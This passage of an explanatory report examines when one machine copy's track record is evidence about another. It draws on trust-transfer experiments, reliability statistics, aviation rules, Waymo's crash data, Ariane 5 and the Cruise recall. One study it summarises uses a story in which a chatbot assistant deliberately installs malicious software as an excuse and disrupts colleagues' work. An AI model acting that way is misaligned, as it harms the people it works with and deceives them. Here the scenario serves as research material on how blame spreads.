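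Such comparisons cannot by themselves show that distrust has spread from one algorithm to the next. Participants in the main studies all read about a failure, so nobody rated the second algorithm without having read about one. They would give the same answers if they simply expected algorithms to make more mistakes than human officials. Longoni and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling participants in some studies that between 35% and 40% of such calculations were wrong, but that figure did not distinguish errors by people from errors by algorithms.

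A study with 403 participants provides better evidence, because it changed how similar participants thought the algorithms were. Some participants read that different states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. Reading this lowered the expected likelihood of error by a second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second person. The corresponding statement about people barely changed how participants judged the second person. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain this pattern, because it should not depend on how similar the algorithms are.

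Longoni and colleagues draw their explanation from social psychology. They argue that people treat algorithms as an outside group, and people tend to see members of outside groups as more alike than members of their own. Participants did rate algorithms as more alike than people, at 5.60 against 4.46 out of 7, and these ratings statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected errors. However, participants rated similarity after predicting the second agent's errors, so some may have wanted to justify their predictions. People may also think programs are alike because they have used many identical copies of the same program, rather than because they see programs as an outside group.

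Several other results show when transference is stronger or weaker:

- Discomfort with technology increased it. In a study of 400 people, the difference between algorithms and people was reliable only among those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort.
- Human oversight removed it. Participants expected a second algorithm to make fewer errors if a person would make the final decision (4.30) than if it worked alone (5.39).
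- Transference between companies was weaker. When a brand had made the error, participants gave another brand an average of 4.21, compared with 5.14 for an algorithm after another algorithm's error.

The last result could matter to robot makers. If customers learn that an algorithm caused one company's accident, they may expect similar accidents from a rival's machines, even if the rival buys its software from an outside supplier.

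Transference could also affect what people do. In three studies, participants imagined having their case handled by an algorithm after a similar algorithm had failed elsewhere, or by a person after another person had failed. They said they would be less likely to apply for benefits or consumer protection if an algorithm handled the case. For one benefit for families with children, the average was 3.97 for the algorithm and 2.93 for the person, where 7 meant least likely to apply. These studies measured what people said they would do, not what they did. As in the main studies, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the failure, because people might prefer a human official even without one.

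*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) studied moral spillover, which occurs when a moral judgement about one individual extends to others. In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot assistant or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In the control version, the assistant installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated the assistant and other assistants of the same kind on several scales, including how likely they were to act immorally.

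The bad act increased this rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7, and for human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Manoli and colleagues therefore conclude that blame spread in both cases. Relative to the blame placed on the individual, however, it spread further among chatbots. The increase for chatbots in general was 63% of the increase for the chatbot that misbehaved, and the corresponding figure for human assistants was 31%.

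The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI. When Ezal was human, the rating for humans barely changed (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as more similar to each other than humans are.

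Another, less surprising explanation is that most participants had much less experience of AI systems than of humans. Everyone has met thousands of humans, so one story about a bad colleague should hardly affect their opinion of humanity, but the same story about an AI system made up more of what participants knew about such systems. If so, blame should spread less as people gain experience with different systems. Manoli and colleagues did not test why the blame spread, so their experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Participants also rated morality rather than trust, and someone may consider a robot incapable of malice but still not trust it to stop in time.

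Both teams asked people to judge broad groups after reading a short account. A crew that works with a robot every day knows much more about it than participants knew about Kentucky's benefits software or AIs in general. The results are therefore a better guide to how the new crew might react to news of an accident than to how the original crew would.

### Do good records spread as readily as bad ones?

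The studies here do not settle whether a machine's failures affect trust in similar machines more than its successes do. They might, since a single failure usually changes trust in the machine itself more than a single success does. But Okuoka and colleagues tested only success, Longoni and colleagues tested only failure, and Manoli and colleagues compared bad behaviour with neutral behaviour. Participants also answered different questions about different machines, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable.

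Experiments on system-wide trust include both good and bad machines, but researchers have mostly looked at whether the bad ones reduce trust in the good ones. Shaw's uninformed students gave the inaccurate drone about the same trust rating as the accurate ones, either because they did not know which drone was inaccurate or because the accurate drones' record made it look better. Either way, they trusted the inaccurate drone more than it deserved. With an armed drone or a factory robot, that could be more dangerous than trusting a good machine too little.

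Bejarano and Williams tested both a good deed and a bad one, with the purple robot either discovering the leak or causing it. People trusted the yellow robot less when the purple robot had caused the leak than when it had discovered it. No version had the purple robot do neither, so it is hard to say how much the good deed raised trust in the yellow robot and how much the bad deed lowered it.

Success and failure may also spread in different directions between tasks. Okuoka and colleagues describe earlier work by Soh and colleagues in which people who watched a single robot succeed at a hard task trusted it more to do an easy one. Trust also transferred more between similar tasks. Failure would plausibly work the other way, so that a robot that fails at an easy task loses trust for harder ones. If people think about copies in the same way, a good record from the crowded first building should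 reassure a crew in a quiet one, while an accident in the quiet building should worry the crew in the crowded one.

One experiment could settle this question. People would watch a machine succeed, fail or do nothing relevant, and then rate their trust in a second machine they had not seen at work. The researchers would need to choose a machine that people trust moderately at first, so that ratings have as much room to rise as to fall.

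### What people might do with an exact copy

None of these studies told participants that any two machines were copies. Okuoka and colleagues used a different vehicle or a drone, Longoni and colleagues asked about an algorithm in another state, and Manoli and colleagues asked about chatbots or AIs in general. Rice and colleagues used different devices in the same vehicle. Bejarano and Williams came closer by using two robots of the same model, but gave them separate names and voices. Shaw told students in the informed group that one of the four drones was less accurate than the rest, which would discourage them from thinking of the drones as identical.

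Okuoka and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with several devices of the same kind, in which the behaviour of one device affected people's trust in the whole group. These experiments are closer to the factory case, although devices of the same kind are not necessarily identical copies.

These studies do not directly test whether identical machines share trust, and their results on similarity are mixed. Telling people that algorithms had little in common reduced transference considerably. But a drone gained as much trust from a car's success as another vehicle did, and different names and suggested capabilities did not change how the pilots judged their drones. Perhaps people respond more to a difference when someone explains why it matters than when they have to interpret it themselves.

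If explanations have this effect, telling people that two robots run identical software should make trust spread further. The increase may be small, because people already assume that algorithms are similar. In a separate check by Longoni and colleagues, 200 people rated how alike the algorithms in the story were. The average rating was 5.34 out of 7 when the story did not mention how similar they were, and 2.63 when it stressed their differences. Calling a robot a copy might instead make people think about differences they would otherwise have ignored, such as its newer brakes or narrower aisles.

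Researchers could test this directly using the two factory crews' situation. People would first work beside a robot that was either reliable or made occasional mistakes. The researchers would then introduce a second robot, describing it to some people as an exact copy, to others as the same model with separately trained software, and to the rest as another company's product. Besides asking about trust, they could record how often people checked the second robot's work and how much room they gave it. The separately trained robot would be the most useful comparison, because it would show whether people care about the copied software or only about a familiar machine.

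## When is one copy's record good evidence about another?

One copy's record is good evidence about another if both run the same software on equally sound hardware, do similar work in similar surroundings, and have learned nothing separately since the copying. A crew can then add the two records together, because it does not matter which unit did a task. Real copies seldom match so closely, and even a small difference between units can reduce the value of a million trials to that of a few thousand or fewer.

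### Why a trial of one copy can count for both

A robot's chance of dropping a part depends on its software, the condition of its body and the situation it faces. If the original and the copy match in all three, they have the same chance of dropping it, so a crew that watches one learns as much about the other. The crew can then combine their records and treat 10,000 lifts by each as 20,000 lifts by the same program.

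Unlike identical copies of a machine, two forklift drivers who took the same course still differ in eyesight, habits and patience, so an employer who has watched one of them for a year knows little about the other.

Rejecting the argument altogether would also make it hard to explain why the first crew trusts the original. They trust it because of lifts it has already done, some of them six years ago. Its motors have worn since then, and the shelf layout has probably changed. If those early lifts are still evidence about how the original will behave tomorrow, then its lifts from last week should be evidence about a copy in the next aisle, because the copy may well resemble today's original more closely than the original of six years ago does.

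One copy's record is strongest as evidence of what another copy can do at all. If the original has carried a 40-kilogram crate up a ramp once, a copy in equally good condition can too. It is harder to predict how often the copy will drop the crate, because any difference between the two machines can affect that.

### What has to match

The two robots' software has to match in full, including the learned parameters, settings such as speed limits, and any maps the program uses. If the manufacturer updates both robots, they are still copies, but their old record comes from a program that neither runs any more.

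The two robots' hardware has to be in similar condition, since the same program will act differently if one robot's camera has slipped by a few degrees. Every copy has the same software faults from the start, whereas wear and damage usually affect one robot at a time. The original's record is therefore better evidence against a fault in the program than against a loose bolt in the copy.

Tasks and surroundings have to be similar too. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 rockets failed on the first Ariane 5, which followed a different flight path. If the first crew has counted the hard cases separately, the new crew can correct for some differences. For instance, to estimate how often their copy will hit someone, they can multiply how often people step out in front of it in their own building by the share of such cases in which the original hit the person.

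Finally, the robots must not have learned different things since the copying. Learning before the copying also makes the original's record weaker evidence. The original learned on the job for six years, so the owner copied the latest of many versions of its program, which may have existed for only a few days. If the robot mostly improved, its full record probably understates how good the copy will be, but learning can also make a machine worse at something it rarely practises. An owner who wants a record that clearly belongs to the copied program has to switch off the learning, let the robot work for a while, and count only that work.

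### What small differences cost

Survey statisticians have a formula for the cost of such differences. A polling firm that interviews four members of one household learns less than it would from four strangers, because people who live together tend to agree. Trials of one robot resemble each other in the same way, since they share its brakes, its building and its quirks. The effective number of trials is the number of fully independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate of the average failure rate:

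N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here N is the total number of trials, m is the number per unit, and r is the correlation between two trials of the same unit. When r is 0, the units do not differ and every trial counts. When r is 1, each unit either always succeeds or always fails, so its whole record counts as one trial.

The formula comes from the variance of the observed failure rate. If N independent trials each fail with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p)/N. If the trials instead come in groups of m from the same unit, and any two trials in a group have correlation r, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large, because each trial is correlated with m − 1 others. This has the same effect as dividing the number of trials by that factor.

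| Units sharing a million trials equally | r = 0 | r = 0.001 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 91,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A single unit's record never counts for more than 1/r trials, or 100 when r is 0.01, however long the unit runs. Beyond that, learning more about the type requires watching more units. By the rule of three, a million trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3 in a million if r is 0, but only rates above about 33 in a million if the trials count as 91,000.

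Even a correlation of 0.01 means large differences between units when failures are rare. The standard deviation of the units' failure rates is √(r × p(1 − p)), where p is now the average rate. If the average is 1%, the standard deviation is one percentage point, as large as the average itself. If the rates follow a beta distribution, about one unit in 20 fails on more than 3% of its tasks. The value of r also depends on the kind of failure. If a failure happens once in a million tasks, the same relative spread between units would mean an r of only about one in a million.

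The groups in the formula don't have to be robots. If 1,000 identical robots perform a million trials across ten factories, and the differences are between factories, the trials fall into ten groups of 100,000. With r at 0.01, they count as about 1,000 independent trials, whereas grouping them by robot would wrongly give about 91,000. Within one factory, lifts of the same box by several copies are no more independent than repeated lifts by one robot, so extra copies help only to the extent that they meet different situations.

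A single robot's record is not enough to estimate r, because r measures differences between units. The factory owner therefore cannot tell from the original alone how much its six years should count for a copy. Running several copies for a few months would probably show this sooner than running the original for a seventh year.

### How much trust a new copy should start with

An owner with a large fleet is better placed. Suppose the fleet fails on 1% of its tasks on average, r is 0.01, and the units' failure rates follow a beta distribution. For a new unit, the fleet's record is then worth 1/r − 1 = 99 trials. The crew should treat the newcomer as if it had already done 99 tasks and failed about once. After k failures in n tasks of its own, its expected failure rate is:

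(0.99 + k) / (99 + n)

If the new copy fails once in its first ten tasks, its expected failure rate rises from 1% to 1.8%. A crew that knew nothing about the fleet and started with a uniform prior would estimate the rate at 2/12, or 17%. A crew that knew the units were identical (r = 0) would leave it at almost exactly 1%, because one more failure hardly changes a record of a million trials.

The crew can start by judging the new copy on the fleet's average, then give more weight to the copy's own record as it completes tasks. How quickly that weight should grow depends on how much units have differed in the past. In this example, the copy's own record outweighs the fleet's after about 100 tasks. That is enough tasks to identify a robot that often drops parts, but far too few to learn anything about its risk of injuring someone.

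### How regulators already share records

Aviation regulators certify the design that copies of an aircraft share, then certify each copy separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design once the manufacturer has shown that it meets the safety rules. Nobody repeats the full set of tests for every aircraft built to that design, but each aircraft still needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get one, it must conform to the type design and be in a condition for safe operation. Pilots, by contrast, must each pass a flight test, even if they trained in the same class.

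A type certificate rests mainly on analysis and testing before the aircraft enters service. The ETOPS rules, which govern how far twin-engined airliners may fly from the nearest suitable airport, also draw on the record of a whole fleet. For decades the usual limit in the United States was 60 minutes' flying time on one engine. In 1985 the FAA began to approve 120 minutes for some aircraft, and later approved 180 minutes and more.

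Under the current American rules, one way for a manufacturer to qualify is through service experience. The world fleet with a given combination of aircraft and engine must normally have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours. The number of engine shutdowns in flight, averaged over 12 months, must also be low enough:

| Time from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
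| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 |

The rules set a length of record suited to a failure that is rare but not extremely rare. At the 180-minute limit, 250,000 engine-hours would produce about five shutdowns. If the FAA judged an engine on exactly that many hours, one that failed at three times the limit would have about a 0.3% chance of passing, and one that failed at 1.5 times the limit would have about a 24% chance. The FAA can accept fewer hours if the manufacturer offers something to compensate, such as experience with the same engine on another aircraft, but a significant part of the record must come from the aircraft in question.

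A fleet's shutdown rate does not show whether both engines on one aircraft are likely to stop together. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the second engine has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of failing during a three-hour diversion, provided the failures are independent. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines would invalidate that calculation, so ETOPS rules restrict work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

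Engineers in other industries can use a "proven in use" argument, in which a component's past service replaces some of the evidence they would otherwise need about how it was developed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows this only if the component has a clearly limited function and its earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Engineers have to analyse any differences between those conditions.

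ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, adds up the hours of all units of the same design. Its most demanding safety level requires 70% confidence that the rate is below one incident per billion hours, which takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. (The factor is 1.2 instead of the 3 in the rule of three because ln 0.30 ≈ −1.2.) Three million cars, each running 400 hours a year, would accumulate that many hours in a year. Few robot makers could match that total, and a robot that learns on the job would also have trouble meeting the requirement for a fixed design.

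### Waymo's pooled record

Waymo publishes a single safety record for its whole fleet of driverless taxis. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 100 million of them in the first half of that year. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, after giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The percentages and differences it reports imply roughly these counts:

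| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

Independent researchers have reached similar results by another method. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study of about 50 million miles driven by the end of 2024, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use Waymo's reported mileage and the companies' crash reports.

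Pooling records from the whole fleet lets researchers study rarer crashes. Teoh and colleagues had data on only three crashes with cyclists, so they could not tell whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers at avoiding them. Waymo's longer record includes nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 65.

The injury figures are low partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that empty cars cannot explain much of the difference, because its count includes people outside its cars and because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

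Waymo's figures allow a rough check of whether its record in one city carries over to another. Its cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the city, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. The crash counts were about 52 in Phoenix, 55 in the San Francisco Bay Area, 58 in Los Angeles, 11 in Austin and 7 in Atlanta. If all five cities had the same underlying rate, differences at least this large would occur nearly one time in five, by a chi-squared test. The data are therefore compatible with a single rate, but they don't rule out moderate differences.

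This supports pooling across the places where Waymo already operates, but the company chose those places, and none of them gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for cities Waymo enters later, or for other companies' driverless cars.

#### Deaths and software updates

Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* to the claim that the cars are already saving lives. Using the same kind of calculation as Kalra and Paddock, he estimates that Waymo must first drive about 300 million miles without a death. When he wrote, the company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he expected it to take around 20 years to cover that distance. The fleet has since grown so much that, at its pace in early 2026, it would have passed 300 million miles about two months after June.

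The distance needed also depends on the benchmark. Koopman assumes that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' figures for Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, give a rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles, because they include every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet that had no fatal crashes over that distance would be clearly better than human drivers, but three crashes would be too many to show much. Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, because it says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

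Koopman's other concern, that software updates can introduce new defects, is harder to address by driving more miles. His calculation assumes that they never do, which he says is unrealistic. He repeated the warning to Streetsblog NYC (2026), which also reported that Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta kept passing school buses with their stop arms out. That behaviour would not appear in a crash record until a car hit somebody.

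Waymo combines the miles driven by its different software and hardware versions into one record. It argues that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, that researchers often combine several manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic emergency braking, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. The company adds that the combined record is meant to measure its overall effect on safety. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, it tests that version separately against its own criteria.

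That distinction is reasonable, and it limits what the record can prove about any one version. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes. At about 3.9 million miles a week, the fleet would have around 21 injury crashes in four weeks instead of 10, which should be enough to notice. But the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, so someone looking only at that rate could easily miss the change.

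A record that covers many versions is better evidence about the company than about any one copy. Waymo's record shows that its way of developing, testing and releasing software has so far produced cars with few injury crashes, which is a good reason to expect the same of the next release. The factory robot's owner has the record of only one robot, and its six good years are little evidence that the maker's next update will be as good.

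### Do people carry trust over to different tasks?

A copy will often do somewhat different work from the original. People appear to use a machine's record on one task to judge how it will do on another when they see both as the same kind of work. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked 32 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted a machine with several tasks. The machine was a real robot that fetched household objects and moved around a mock apartment in one experiment, and a simulated self-driving car in the other. Each participant watched it succeed at two similar tasks or fail at both, then gave new ratings for three tasks they had not seen it do.

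After the household demonstrations, trust in an unseen task of the same kind differed from trust in the observed one by 0.28 points on average. For a task of a different kind, the gap was 1.78 points. Among people who saw the car succeed, the gap was smaller for easier driving tasks (1.25 points) than for harder ones (2.43). Failures, by contrast, seemed to lower trust more in harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant. Participants had sorted the tasks into groups before the demonstrations, which may have encouraged them to treat tasks in the same group alike.

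Soh and colleagues then built models that give each task its own level of trust and link those levels by how similar the tasks are. One uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. In simplified form, the link between two tasks at distance d is e^(−d²). It is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 at distance one and 0.02 at distance two, so watching the robot pick up a bottle affects trust in its handling of a can far more than trust in its steering. These models predicted people's ratings better than earlier ones that used a single level of trust for all tasks. A crew could reasonably weight the trials in a copy's record the same way, by how similar each was to the current job.

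Trust earned in one setting may not carry over to another. Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, had people work with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on a virtual spaceship. The participants then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they trusted the same robot to do ten new jobs. A control group saw the robot only in the warehouse, standing still. Among 51 people, median trust was 3.4 for those who had worked with the robot and 3.3 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

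The one exception was fixing broken equipment, for which median trust was 3.5 among those who had worked with the robot and 2 in the control group. Those who had worked with the robot on the spaceship had seen a welding tool come out of its body, and the control group had no way of knowing the tool was there. So people did carry over their knowledge of what the robot could do, but not a general opinion of how well it worked.

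Law and colleagues next tested 29 more people with a robot that made mistakes during its introduction. It misheard an instruction, failed to recognise a damaged tube, got its welder stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. Average trust in the warehouse was again almost the same, at 3.35. This is weak evidence that people forgot the faults when the setting changed, because the robot corrected most of its mistakes within moments and a moderate loss of trust could have gone undetected in groups this small.

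In a third study, 52 people watched videos of the robot doing warehouse jobs and rated their trust in it for other jobs. Those who found two jobs more similar did not, on the whole, trust the robot more. Law and colleagues found a positive relation between similarity and trust in 12 participants, a negative one in 23 and none in 17, and concluded that trust transfer depends solely on the individual. Four pairs of jobs per person are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a relation based on four points can easily be positive or negative by chance.

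The two teams may have found different results because Soh and colleagues kept the machine in the same setting and compared each person's ratings before and after a demonstration, which makes small changes easier to detect. Neither team introduced a second robot. But if people do not transfer their opinion of one robot from a spaceship to a warehouse, the factory owner can't assume that anyone will transfer it from one building to another, even if the evidence justifies doing so.

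### Knowing why a machine acts

A record of good performance may be the wrong basis for some kinds of trust, no matter how many copies contribute to the record. Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish "thin" trust from "thick" trust. Thin trust requires only predictable and reliable behaviour in known conditions, and it is all that soldiers need in a rifle or a truck. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation. To judge what a comrade will do in a new situation, they have to know the beliefs and desires behind his actions.

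Roff and Danks argue that autonomous weapons fit neither case well. A weapon that can plan for itself may do something new even in familiar conditions, so its behaviour is hard to predict. Soldiers are also unlikely to know its reasons, and human ideas of belief and desire may not apply to it. More autonomy could therefore lead to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

This is a serious objection to relying on a track record alone, but it does not count against sharing trust between copies in particular. Whatever makes a robot choose a route or stop for a person is in its software and learned parameters, so an exact copy has it too. Copies may even be easier to understand in this way than people are. Someone who understands one soldier's motives still has to get to know the next soldier, but someone who understands why the original robot slows down near ladders also understands why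 the copy does, until one of them learns something new.

But this understanding is in people's heads, so copying the software does not give it to the new crew. Roff and Danks suggest assigning each weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with animals, or having whole units train with it in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. They also suggest changing how armies develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands them. In the factory, a member of the first crew could spend a week with the second, explaining what the robot does when someone blocks its path, and why. The second crew would not need to repeat that week when the owner bought a third copy.

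## What happens to the other copies when one fails?

If copies share a record of success, they have to share a record of failure too. A fault in one copy's software is in all the others and will cause the same failure under the same conditions, so an identical backup does not protect against it. But engineers who find the fault can remove it from every copy with one update, which no employer can do with a bad habit that a thousand drivers have learned.

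### How a common cause defeats a backup

Suppose a robot has two emergency-stop controllers, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the failures are independent, both controllers fail once in a million times. But if a tenth of each controller's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fault in shared software, both fail about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often.

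Engineers call this common-cause failure, the failure of several units for the same reason. The reason may be shared software, but it can also be a shared design, a mechanic's repeated mistake or a flood. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. As the engineering-software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model*, it assumes that a common cause disables every unit in the group. If p is the chance that one unit fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, the chance that all n units fail together is approximately:

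βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p at one in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two units fail together | Three units fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the controllers fail independently, adding a third controller makes total failure a thousand times rarer, but if a tenth of failures have a common cause, it makes almost no difference. Even if only 0.1% of failures have a common cause, two controllers are twice as likely to fail together as they would be if they failed independently. Engineers would need to see thousands of failures to measure a share that small.

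When exact copies receive the same inputs at the same time, nearly all their software failures have a common cause. Copies in different buildings rarely face the same situation at the same moment, so a shared fault usually makes them fail one at a time. The danger for a large fleet is an event that affects every copy at once, such as a bad update or a date that the software mishandles.

Suppose an owner has 1,000 robots, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring somebody this year. The owner should expect one injury, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more injuries is about 0.4%. If a single event would cause every robot to injure somebody, and they would injure nobody otherwise, there is a 99.9% chance of no injuries and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. An owner could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, but couldn't tell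 from a long record without injuries which one applies.

If the new factory crew trusts the copy because of the original robot's six good years, the original crew should trust their own robot less when the copy hits somebody, at least until they know why. In the controller example, once one unit has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same occasion is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. People tend to blame AI systems in general for one system's error, which is often unfair, but suspecting an exact copy is reasonable. The suspicion should end if an inspector finds that the cause was a fault in that one robot, such as a loose bolt.

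### Would separately written programs fail separately?

One possible defence is to avoid copies. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same job, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. This works very well if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently of each other. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it, and then went through a million more.

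Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from geometry. The programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and one way to do this is to measure the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults found in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,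 or that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

Knight and Leveson were careful about how far they generalised, because the programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and there was only one task. They published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* after supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. They claimed only that a calculation that assumes independent failures will overestimate how reliable voting makes a system, not that voting is useless.

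A repetition with AI programmers supports both parts of that claim. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and accepted 48 of their programs, written in three programming languages. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, although for some of them the reason may be the quality of their programs more than the voting, since two perfect programs will always outvote a bad one.

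Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was not to blame for the shared faults they had found. Either way, the programs' authors in each study worked from the same specification, and using a different programming language or AI model does not change its contents.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit of voting is achieved in practice, using programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30% of that improvement.

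Those programs at least differed from each other, because a language model seldom writes exactly the same program twice. When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, exact copies of it will normally give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a majority vote among three copies will not correct the error.

### Two identical guidance units on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. It had two guidance units to measure its movements, one active and one on standby in case the first failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that both units failed for the same reason, within a fraction of a second of each other.

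The units had identical hardware and software. The standby unit failed first. Its software tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767, and the unit's computer shut down. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

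Shutting down a unit after an error makes sense if a component has broken, because the other unit is probably still working. The Inquiry Board traces this design to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. But this error was in the software, so both computers shut down even though their hardware was fine, and a third identical unit would have done the same.

The software's good record came from Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred. Its engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They had reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

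The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for a while so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment, which they did once, in 1989. The Inquiry Board presumes that engineers kept it on Ariane 5 because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The good record therefore contributed to the accident, because it was a reason to leave the software alone and made thorough testing seem less necessary. Engineers had planned to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The Inquiry Board writes that there was "a definite risk" in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation for the new rocket. More Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, but a ground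 test with signals simulating Ariane 5's planned flight would have.

A factory owner could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the original robot has never carried a load faster than walking pace, its six-year record is no evidence of how its software handles higher speeds. Installing two copies in the new building, one as a backup for the other, would not reduce the risk of the software failing at those speeds.

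The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error. The second recommendation is useful even when nobody has found the fault, because copies that share it would keep sending estimates instead of all stopping.

### One crash and a fleet of 950

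On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly classified this as a collision from the side. As a result, the car stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward, when it should have stayed where it was.

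Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its cars and estimated that all of them had the defect. Only one car had dragged anybody, but the others would have responded the same way to the same collision. A recall for a mechanical defect often covers many vehicles that turn out to be sound, but Cruise could identify the affected cars from its software release records.

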